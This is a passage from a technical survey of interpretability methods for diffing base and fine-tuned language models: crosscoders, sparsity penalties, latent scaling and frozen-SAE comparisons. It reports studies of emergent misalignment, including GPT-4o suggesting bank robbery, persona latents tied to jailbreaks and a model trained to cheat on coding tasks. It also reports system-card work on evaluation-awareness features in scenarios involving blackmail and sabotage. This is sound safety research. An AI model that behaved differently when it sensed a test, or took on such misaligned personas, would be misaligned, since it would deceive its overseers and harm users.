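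Dumas, Minder and Nanda write in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) that the penalty can erase a concept from the base decoder even if it is only slightly more important in the chat model. According to the derivation, this can happen only to features close to the threshold. With λ = 4 and a gain of 1.1, the crosscoder mislabels a feature as chat-only if its size in the base model is between 1.82 and 2.05. For a gain of 1.5, the range is 1.33 to 2.29. Below the range, the latent disappears from both models, and above it, the score stays under 0.9. So complete shrinkage mostly affects weak features that became considerably stronger, and a larger λ would extend the problem to features that started out stronger.

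The exact zeros come from adding the two lengths in the penalty. Lindsey and colleagues considered using the length of the joined vector instead, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). With that penalty, the pressure to shrink the base vector fades as it becomes short compared with the chat vector, so its length never quite reaches zero. They found that the joined version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and they suggest it for work where model-specific features don't matter. For model diffing they kept the sum, which makes exclusive latents easy to see but also creates false ones.

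A difference in overall scale makes this worse. If activations are generally larger in the chat model, a weak feature with no relative change can exceed the threshold there but not in the base model. This may partly explain why L1 crosscoders find more chat-only latents than base-only ones. In Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues found about 225 chat-only latents and 60 base-only ones, and they were unsure whether the difference came from the model or their training setup.

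### Latent decoupling

The L1 penalty can also produce a false chat-only latent when the feature hasn't changed. Suppose a shared latent has strength 10 and two decoder vectors of length 1. It adds λ × 10 × (1 + 1) = 20λ to the loss. Two latents could replace it, both firing on the same tokens at the same strength, one with a decoder vector only for the base model and the other with one only for the chat model. The reconstruction would be identical and the penalty would still be λ × [10 × (1 + 0) + 10 × (0 + 1)] = 20λ, so the loss would be the same. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

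For an unchanged feature, one shared latent and a pair of model-specific latents give the same loss, but the pair takes up an extra place in the dictionary. When fine-tuning changes some of the contexts in which a feature fires, splitting it can save a place instead. Suppose refusal fires on violent requests in both models, on insults only in the base model, and on medical questions only in the chat model. The clearest description would use three latents: a shared one for violent requests, a base-only one for insults and a chat-only one for medical questions. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, one for everything that triggers refusal in the base model and one for everything that triggers it in the chat model. But this makes refusal of violent requests look new when it isn't. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of base-only and chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder, with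 nearly parallel decoder vectors.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling to find out whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model. They keep the latent's strengths and its chat decoder vector d, and look for the multiple β that best fits the base activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d − h_base(x)‖²

The sum runs over tokens, and this is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

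β_base = Σ f(x) (d · h_base(x)) / (‖d‖² Σ f(x)²)

The same calculation on the chat activations gives β_chat. The ratio ν = β_base/β_chat should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Even a truly chat-specific latent may not reach 0, because in superposition its direction overlaps with those of other features.

In a simplified setting where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, Minder and colleagues show that β equals that strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. The ratio for Case A is therefore 10/15, or 0.67. In Case B, refusal has the same strength in both models but is present in the base model on only two thirds of the tokens, so the ratio is also 0.67. Latent scaling measures how much of a latent the base model already had, but it can't distinguish a change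 in strength from a change in frequency.

Minder and colleagues compute two more ratios to find out why a latent falsely appears to be chat-only. In complete shrinkage, the base model's part of the concept is left in the reconstruction error. The error ratio detects this by fitting the latent to what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In latent decoupling, other base latents reproduce the concept, so the reconstruction ratio fits the latent to the crosscoder's reconstructions instead. They accept a latent as chat-specific when its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

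These cut-offs are fairly loose. Suppose an old feature becomes six times as strong and the penalty removes its base decoder vector. Its error ratio would be about 1/6, or 0.17, and its reconstruction ratio would be near 0, so it would pass both tests. "Chat-specific" is therefore best read as "much weaker in the base model", and calling a feature new would need further evidence.

### BatchTopK sparsity

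The alternative to the L1 penalty is to limit the number of active latents directly. BatchTopK multiplies each latent's strength on each token by the sum of the latent's two decoder lengths, then ranks the results across a batch of tokens. For an average of 100 latents per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 100,000 largest values and sets the others to zero, so a difficult token can use more than 100 latents and an easy one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's result no longer depends on the rest of its batch.

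Once a latent is active, the length of its decoder vectors adds no penalty. This removes the λfn term from the derivation above, so the best base length is c. Latent decoupling also becomes inefficient, because two latents take up two of the limited active slots on every token where one shared latent would take up one. In the refusal example, the three-latent solution activates one latent for a violent request, while the two-latent solution activates two.

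But BatchTopK doesn't remove the bias towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. *Delta-Crosscoder* identifies the same bias as a reason ordinary crosscoders miss the small, rare changes made by narrow fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias by giving each model its own budget. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but the number that passed latent scaling did not increase. There seems to be a trade-off, because a preference for shared latents protects against false exclusives but may also hide small real ones.

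### Results on Gemma and other models

In the first crosscoder results, latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They found between 4,000 and 5,000 latents exclusive to each model, most of them hard to interpret, and almost all the rest were shared. Kissane and colleagues found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents. Both teams used the L1 penalty, which creates a peak at the end of the scale by setting weak base-model decoder vectors to exactly zero.

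Minder and colleagues tested this by training two crosscoders, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token.

| Label | Δ | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |
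| No label | the rest | 15,546 | 11,216 |

Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 had a latent scaling ratio above 0.6, and Minder and colleagues counted these as false. If fine-tuning only strengthened a feature, a ratio above 0.6 means that the feature became less than 1.67 times as strong. Only one of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder was false by this test. With a stricter limit of 0.2, 13 latents in the L1 crosscoder and 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder were specific to the chat model.

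The unlabelled latents deserve more attention than they have had. Some have probably stopped firing, but the group also includes every feature that grew to between 1.25 and 5 times its original strength or fell to between 20% and 80% of it. If fine-tuning mostly reweights features, many of the important changes should be in this group. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only latents and acknowledge that they left the shared and base-only latents relatively unexplored.

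In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of the shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. For the other 39% in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the length ratio does not cleanly measure gain.

Under BatchTopK, Δ agreed well with latent scaling across latents. Minder and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. (A high Δ should go with a low ratio, so these figures presumably give the size of the correlation without its sign.) The agreement with the error ratio is partly built in. In a crosscoder that minimises squared error without a penalty, the error ratio equals

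(‖d_base‖ / ‖d_chat‖) × the cosine similarity of the two vectors

When the vectors are parallel, the error ratio and Δ therefore contain the same information. The 0.87 confirms that the penalty was distorting Δ, but it isn't independent evidence that the high-scoring latents are new. In the formula, rotation lowers the error ratio without affecting Δ, which may explain why 301 latents could pass the strict test when only 134 had a Δ above 0.9.

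The content of the latents provides further independent support. In an automated test of how well a language model could explain each latent, the L1 chat-only latents that latent scaling had identified as the most suspect scored low. The BatchTopK latents were about equally interpretable throughout. They included latents for stereotypes, false statements by the user and requests for harmful instructions. Patching experiments on the same crosscoders also favoured Δ under BatchTopK but not under L1.

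The false latents may also help explain an earlier finding by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that exclusive features fire unusually often. In the L1 crosscoder, latents that fired more often had higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), so some of these frequent features were probably products of shrinkage. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because exclusive latents also fired more often under BatchTopK.

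Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the last two rows of the table, the original model had already been fine-tuned, and the new training added medical knowledge or reasoning.

| Fine-tuned model | L1 exclusive | L1 false | BatchTopK exclusive | BatchTopK false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
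| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron-Qwen-1.5B, reasoning by reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

An L1 crosscoder was least reliable where fine-tuning had changed the model least. In the medical and reasoning models, nearly all the exclusive latents it found were false positives, and BatchTopK found none. We would expect this if fine-tuning mostly reweighted existing features, but also if it added a few new features that were left out because shared features used up the budget. The zeros are therefore only moderate evidence for reweighting.

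### A comparison of two tuned models

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, applied a BatchTopK crosscoder to Gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned model, and a version trained further with SimPO. They found no latent with a Δ below 0.1 or above 0.9, and most scores were between 0.3 and 0.6. They judged these differences too subtle to interpret. But if a feature was only rescaled, a Δ of 0.3 means that it lost 40% of its strength, and 0.6 means that it gained 25%. Changes of that size could easily affect behaviour. These scores may reflect the reweighting that SimPO caused, but the researchers set them aside because they found no exclusive latents.

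They instead compared each tuned model with the original pre-trained one, and found 113 latents specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. The language model Claude 3 Opus sorted the latents into categories, and Boughorbel and colleagues compared each category's share of the two totals. They report that the share for instruction-following increased by 151.7% and the share for hallucination detection fell by 68.5%. These correspond to changes from 2 latents to 4 and from 4 to 1. The 32.8% increase for safety is a change from 18 latents to 19, and the percentage is larger than the change in count because the SimPO total is smaller. Retraining either crosscoder with a different random seed could plausibly change the counts by that much, so these percentages are not good evidence about what SimPO does.

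### New concepts and old concepts in new places

BatchTopK and latent scaling correct errors about whether the base model represents a concept on the tokens where a latent fires, but they don't establish whether it represents the same concept elsewhere. As a result, Minder and colleagues can't distinguish latents that chat-tuning created from existing ones that merely shifted their activation patterns, which they describe as a significant limitation.

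Because both models share a latent's activation strength, a crosscoder can make an existing feature look new. Suppose the base model uses its refusal direction for violent requests, and the chat model also uses it for medical questions. A latent that fires only on the medical questions needs no base decoder vector, so its Δ is 1. Latent scaling would also give a ratio near 0, because the refusal direction is absent from the base model's activations whenever this latent fires. The latent looks chat-specific by both measures, although fine-tuning only extended an old feature to a new context.

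It can be hard to tell whether a concept is new, as one latent from Gemma 2 2B shows. The latent had a strength of 57 on the question "When were you scared?" and only 16 on "When are people scared?" Chat-tuning might have created a concept for questions about the model's own experiences. Or the base model may already have had a concept for personal questions to the other person in a conversation, which chat-tuning then applied to questions put to the model. Both explanations are compatible with a high Δ and a low ratio.

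Dumas and colleagues see some benefit in this behaviour. A crosscoder will create a chat-specific latent for an old concept in a new context, whereas an SAE trained only on the chat model may use one latent for all contexts, which makes the change hard to detect. A crosscoder can therefore help a researcher find the right tokens even if the latent is wrongly taken to represent a new concept. To check whether the concept is new, we could take the latent's chat decoder vector and search for other text on which the base model's activations point strongly in that direction. If the direction represents the same concept there, the concept isn't new.

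## Measuring how often and how strongly existing features fire

In a crosscoder, the two models share one activation strength per latent, so the strengths can't show that a feature has started to fire more often. Researchers can detect this with a simpler design, in which they freeze a single SAE, use it to encode both models' activations on the same text, and compare each latent's strengths token by token. The decoder vectors are the same for both models, so any change that the dictionary can express appears in the strengths.

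An SAE trained on the original model probably has no latent for anything that fine-tuning added. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned model might have one, and that latent would not fire on the original model's activations. Using both SAEs doubles the work, but the second may detect additions that the first can't represent.

### Splitting the mean into frequency and strength

A latent's mean activation over all tokens is its firing frequency p multiplied by s, its mean strength on the tokens where it fires. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, calculate p as the fraction of tokens on which a latent is above zero. To find latents that respond to space, they subtract each latent's frequency on general image questions from its frequency on questions about spatial relations. For model diffing, we would keep the text fixed and subtract one model's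 frequency from the other's.

The table applies this to the refusal feature, which originally fires on 2% of tokens with a strength of 10. Case C appears twice because the result depends on whether the encoder has a threshold.

| Case | Mean | Frequency | Strength when firing | Tokens on which it fires in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 2% | 10 | – |
| A, gain | 0.30 | 2% | 15 | 2% |
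| B, firing frequency | 0.30 | 3% | 10 | 2% |
| C, offset, no threshold | 0.30 | 100% | 0.30 | 2% |
| C, offset, threshold of 8 | 0.202 | 2% | 10.1 | 2% |
| D, context | 0.20 | 2% | 10 | 0% |

Cases A and B have the same mean but different frequencies and strengths. Case D matches the original on all three statistics, so we can detect it only by checking whether the latent fires on the same tokens in both models. If the encoder has no threshold, an offset of 0.1 makes the feature fire on every token. With a threshold of 8, the frequency doesn't change and the mean rises by only 1%, even though the activations have moved as far along the refusal direction, on average, as in Case A. The frequency would rise slightly if some tokens had strengths just below 8.

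When both quantities change, we can divide the change in the mean exactly:

change in mean = (p′ − p) × (s + s′)/2 + (s′ − s) × (p + p′)/2

Here p′ and s′ are the values in the fine-tuned model. If the frequency rises from 2% to 2.5% and the strength from 10 to 12, the mean rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Frequency accounts for 0.055 of the increase and strength for 0.045.

This split is misleading when a gain lifts weak activations over the encoder's threshold. Suppose that refusal has a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens and 6 on another 3%, and that the threshold is 8. After a gain of 1.5, the latent fires on all 4% instead of 1%, but its mean strength when firing rises only from 10 to 10.5, because the new firings have a strength of 9. The only change is a 50% gain, yet the feature appears to fire four times as often at almost the same strength. Comparing only the tokens on which the latent fires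 in both models gives the correct change, from 10 to 15. Reading the encoder's values before it applies the threshold is better still, since that also shows the change from 6 to 9 and the small offset in Case C.

TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest strengths on each token and set the rest to zero, so a latent can stop firing because other latents grew, even if its own value before the cut stayed the same. If the SAE keeps 64 latents per token, the firing frequencies of all latents add up to 64 in both models, so if one latent fires more often, at least one other must fire less often.

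### How much text a rare feature requires

Many latents fire on fewer than one token in a thousand, so a small change in frequency is easy to confuse with sampling noise. For two independent samples of n tokens each, the number needed to put the difference z standard errors from zero is

n = z² × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)²

Suppose a latent's frequency rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. In a dictionary of 100,000 latents, each comparison could produce a false alarm, so we need a strict threshold, such as five standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 1.7 million comparisons, or an average of 0.06 times across the dictionary. For this threshold, the formula gives 25 × 0.0022 / 0.0002², or about 1.4 million tokens per model. With that many tokens, the measured difference has only a 50% chance of exceeding five standard errors, because noise lowers the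 measurement as often as it raises it. An 80% chance would take about 1.9 million tokens per model.

The number of tokens needed to detect a change in firing rate grows quickly for rarer latents. Detecting a rise from 0.001% to 0.0012% takes about 137 million tokens, whereas detecting a doubling from 0.10% to 0.20% takes 75,000. Changes in strength are often easier to detect. If the standard deviation of a latent's strengths is half their mean, detecting a 20% gain takes about 310 firings per model, or roughly 310,000 tokens per model for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens.

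These figures assume that tokens are independent, but a latent's firings within a document are correlated. If a document is about weapons, a weapons latent may fire hundreds of times in it. For documents of m tokens, we should multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between firings in the same document. With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of just 0.01, the multiplier is about 11, so the required sample grows from 1.4 million tokens to about 15 million. If a latent fired on either every token in a document or none of them, we would need 1.4 million documents.

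Running identical text through both models reduces the number of tokens needed, because tokens on which the latent fires in both models, or in neither, add no noise to the difference. If the latent starts firing on 0.05% of tokens and stops firing on 0.03%, the net rise is still 0.02 percentage points, but 500,000 tokens are enough before the correction for documents. This advantage disappears when each model writes its own responses, because the two texts no longer match.

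### Persona features in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), the best-known use of a fixed dictionary, involved only 44 prompts, so it could find only large changes. The paper studied OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad data. Such training can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. For instance, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

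The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token, on the middle layer of the base model, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the narrow fine-tuning. For each latent, they averaged the activation over the tokens of the 44 prompts, excluding the system message, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, eight fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.

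Next, they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents by adding the latent's decoder vector to the activations at every token. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, adjusted the steering strength for each so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and ended up with ten latents. As a further test, they repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, without the evaluation prompts. The first four latents in the table had the strongest steering effects.

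| Latent | Rank on evaluation prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Satire and sarcasm | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | outside the top 1,000 |
| Opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
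| First-person narrative | 573 | outside the top 1,000 |

None of the nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona latent is among the ten, and a cut-off at 100 would have caught four of the ten. The ranking was useful for reducing 2.1 million candidates to 1,000, but finding the ones that mattered required steering.

In pre-training text, the toxic persona latent fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions, especially those that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted character. In random pairings, a jailbreak of this type produced a higher peak activation than a harmless prompt 96% of the time, and a higher one than another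 type of jailbreak 93% of the time.

The rise in this one latent separated every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues tested from every aligned one. This isn't an independent test, since the ranking had used some of the same misaligned models. The results on mixed good and bad data are more impressive. With only 5% bad examples, the latent rose substantially while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

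Training on wrong advice may strengthen the toxic persona feature because doing so reduces prediction error. Adding the feature's vector to the original GPT-4o, with no other change, improved the model's predictions on all of the datasets of wrong advice and worsened them on almost all of the datasets of correct advice. The feature came from the base model and the original chat model already responded to it, so this is some of the clearest evidence that reweighting an existing feature can produce a new behaviour.

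Wang and colleagues ranked latents by mean activation, so we don't know what kind of reweighting occurred. The latent could have fired more often or more strongly, or the fine-tuned model could have added a constant vector that lifted it into the top 64 on more tokens. They also found that the latent's average activation on a single prompt was enough to tell aligned from misaligned models, but this worked better with prompts meant to provoke misalignment than with unrelated ones. That seems to favour a change that depends on context, although a constant offset could look similar if the latent was close to the top-64 cutoff only on the provocative prompts.

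The researchers acknowledge that this was also a fairly easy audit, because they already knew about the behaviour, it was common, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. The latent is less helpful for misalignment that arises in other ways. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave a few malicious answers, often mixed with incoherent ones, but the toxic persona latent wasn't very active in them. The researchers suspect this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment.

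### The same comparison on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, improved the control by comparing a misaligned model with a second fine-tune that had learned good answers in the same domain, rather than with the original model. A latent that rises simply because both models have read a lot of medical text then cancels out. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on medical, legal and security data, and used published SAEs with 131,000 to 262,000 latents.

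Only 7–27% of latents had any change in mean activation after fine-tuning, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. The other 73–93% may also have changed in ways the comparison couldn't detect, because it again used just 44 prompts. If those prompts contained a thousand tokens with 64 active latents each, there would be 64,000 firings, so fewer than half of the 131,000 latents could fire even once. A latent that never fires on the prompts has a change of exactly zero, while one that does fire will almost always change at least slightly. The 7–27% may therefore be little more than the share of latents that fired at all. The concentration of change in a few latents is more informative, because it compares latents that did fire.

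Vetter and colleagues examined the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases in each domain. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and responded to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. But in all four models, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play increased, while latents for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity decreased. The researchers chose about 30 latents per model from these lists by reading their descriptions.

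About a fifth of the chosen latents caused misalignment when the researchers steered an aligned model with them. The most effective was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, which made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. As a control, the researchers steered with 50 random latents from the same top 200 in each of three models. At each latent's best steering strength, the random latents made 0.06–0.20% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen ones.

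Among the latents tested, all from the top 200 by size of change, rank did not correlate with steering effect. This is a serious problem for audits that examine only the first entries in a ranked list. The ranking could still be useful, because the test did not compare the top 200 with the rest of the dictionary. A latent's effect under steering can also exceed its role in the fine-tuned model. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the latents that most strongly induced misalignment did not remove it across domains. Ablating persona directions during training is a different test from steering.

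The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful latents, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did. Text that activates a feature won't necessarily train the model to activate it more. Training strengthens a feature only if a higher activation helps the model predict the training text, as it did for wrong advice in GPT-4o.

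### Latent similarity in Gemma 3 1B

A single similarity score for the whole dictionary is harder to interpret. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, separately on four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the other three. On held-out examples of each task, he measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations before and after training. He then ran both sets of activations through a frozen SAE with 262,000 latents and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting latent strengths.

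| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the features changed a lot even though the activations barely changed. But the activations may have changed more than their cosine similarity of 0.96 suggests. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by 28% of their length. A large component common to all tokens would also raise the similarity. If such a component makes up 90% of the squared length and fine-tuning leaves it alone, the remaining 10% must have a similarity of 0.6, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The SAE subtracts its bias before encoding, which would remove much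 of the common component, so a latent similarity near 0.6 could be the same change measured without most of that component.

A small change near the encoder's threshold can switch a latent on or off, which lowers the latent score further. The latent and activation scores can also rank fine-tunes differently. At layer 22, refusal training changed the activations slightly less than tool-calling training did, but it changed the latents far more.

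To identify the features involved, Chopra found the main directions of the activation difference, added each to the original model's activations, and counted which latents switched on or off. Before finding those directions, he subtracted the average difference, which removes any constant offset, so the method can't detect Case C. It also identifies the latents that would switch if the original activations moved in one direction, which may not be the ones that fire differently in the fine-tuned model.

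### Comparisons on production models

At least one developer, Anthropic, has used this design on models it was about to release. For the 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. They confirmed that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then compared an early snapshot with the final model. On each of several datasets, they ranked features by how much their average activation per token changed.

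Features for fake or fictional material were among the ten largest increases on tests of misaligned behaviour. One for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on a set of synthetic scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, first on a test of research sabotage, third on financial crimes and fifth on blackmail. The result on the synthetic scenarios is the easiest to interpret because Anthropic measured only the prompts, which were the same for both snapshots. On the other tests, the averages included the model's responses, so a feature's average could have risen just because the final model more often wrote that it was being tested.

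Anthropic's interpretation is that the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition became more salient, which would be a case of reweighting. Steering provided some support for this. The final model took no misaligned actions in 100 of the synthetic scenarios, but suppressing features or directions related to test awareness raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features had no such effect. For many of the relevant directions, though, the rate stayed between zero and 5%.

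Feature activations barely changed on documents resembling pre-training data but changed a lot on ordinary chat prompts, mostly in features for the format of a conversation. Even on the misalignment tests, many of the top ten features were about formatting or code. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but cautioned that the experiments were far from conclusive.

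These per-token averages can rise because features fire on more tokens or because they fire more strongly on the same tokens. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarised the result as features related to evaluations having "activated more frequently", which may be true, but the averages alone don't establish it.

Later system cards continued the practice. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for narrative storytelling had the second-largest increase on tests of blackmail and of framing someone for a crime. A feature for refusing harmful or manipulative instructions had the fifth-largest decrease on the blackmail test. The model may have come to treat the scenario as a story, which would make the drop in refusal less alarming. Anthropic suggests this possibility but calls the significance of these trends unclear. It also tracked a hand-picked set of features during reinforcement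 learning and saw no substantial increase in those for deception or test awareness.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a section on white-box model diffing. According to *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts during post-training and monitored features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, places the SAE at a middle layer of a post-training snapshot, as for Sonnet 4.5. Monitoring chosen features requires less text than ranking all of them because fewer comparisons produce fewer false alarms, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought to include.

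### Transfer and reconstruction error

These comparisons all require the SAE to still work after fine-tuning, and the evidence on that is mixed. Naghashyar and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that SAEs largely transfer from base to fine-tuned models, while Chopra cites Kissane and colleagues as evidence that reconstruction is fragile after fine-tuning. Anthropic's SAE remained stable across snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, but the CLIP dictionary that Morelli and colleagues tested failed completely after ordinary fine-tuning. Transfer probably depends on how much training changes the model, and Wang and colleagues warn that longer fine-tuning than theirs might require crosscoders.

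How well an SAE transfers also depends on the input, so a single transfer score can hide poor performance on part of it. Naghashyar and colleagues took SAEs made for the language model Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on LLaVA-More, a model that adds image input to it. The SAEs trained on text tokens left 0.5% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 3.7% for those trained on image tokens. The text SAEs also needed only about a ninth as many tokens, and their decoder vectors stayed close to the original directions, while those of the image SAEs rotated a lot in the early layers. The researchers therefore based their feature comparison on the text SAEs.

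When fine-tuning adds a direction that the dictionary lacks, some of it may leak into old latents, which is the circularity problem again, and the rest goes into the reconstruction error. A comparison of latents should therefore include the change in that error, but the average change can hide a rare feature. Suppose that activations have a squared length of 1,000 and that the SAE normally leaves 100 of it unexplained. Fine-tuning then adds a new feature, as in Case E, which fires at strength 10 on 2% of tokens and is perpendicular to everything the dictionary can express. This doubles the squared error on those tokens to 200, but the average rises only from 100 to 102. If the feature fired on one token in 10,000, the average would be 100.01, and any check for a stable average would pass. Subtracting the original model's error from the fine-tuned model's error on each token, and reading the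 passages with the largest increases, would give a much better chance of finding the feature.

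## Dictionaries that let one feature fire at different times in two models

A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation strength for both models, so a concept that fires at different times in the two can be split into two latents that each look exclusive to one model. Anthropic's researchers found signs of this in 2025.

### Matching sets of exclusive latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. They counted a latent as exclusive to one model if its relative decoder norm was below 0.05 or above 0.95. The two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and those the researchers could interpret fired in similar contexts in both models, such as conversations with a chatbot. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's base model for human-assistant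 conversations at odds with Claude's training.

If fine-tuning had mainly added concepts, the tuned model would have extra latents, but the base model would not be expected to have just as many on the same subjects. The exclusive latents also fired on about ten times as many tokens as the shared ones.

Other crosscoders don't show the same symmetry. In Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues found almost four times as many chat-only latents as base-only ones, and Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had more than twice as many. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that the equal numbers come from something specific to Anthropic's models or training set-up. It is also possible that Gemma has a similar symmetry, but that its chat version's larger activations hide it by pushing latents towards the chat-only end of the scale.

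### Competition for latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated latent density by generating artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known list of features, some shared and some exclusive to one model. Exclusive latents were no denser than shared ones with 450 features and 4,096 latents, but were clearly denser with 700 features and 1,024 latents.

Their explanation starts from the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents. An exclusive latent helps to reconstruct only one model, so when places in the dictionary are limited, it must fire about twice as often as a shared one to be equally worth including. It can do so by covering several unrelated features, which would explain why so many exclusive latents are hard to interpret.

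This accounts for a factor of two, but not for a factor of ten. Complete shrinkage may explain some of the remaining difference.

### How one feature becomes a pair

The first toy model did not reproduce the symmetry. The number of exclusive latents for each imaginary model followed the number of exclusive features it had. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also checked whether chat transcripts in the crosscoder's training data caused the symmetry. Removing them reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the numbers for the two models stayed balanced.

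A second toy model did reproduce it. Its two models drew their features from a common pool, and each feature had its own probability of firing in both at the same time. The crosscoder represented features with a low probability as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that something similar happens to refusal. The base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing, while the tuned model's version also depends on what the human asked.

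Case D shows why. Refusal fires at strength 10 on 2% of tokens in each model, but on different tokens. A single latent that covers both sets fires on 4% of tokens, and the feature is active in each model on only half of those. The latent's squared error is lowest when it adds 5 to each model on all of those tokens, which still leaves half of the feature's squared contribution unexplained. Two latents with the same direction, one base-only and one chat-only, explain all of it.

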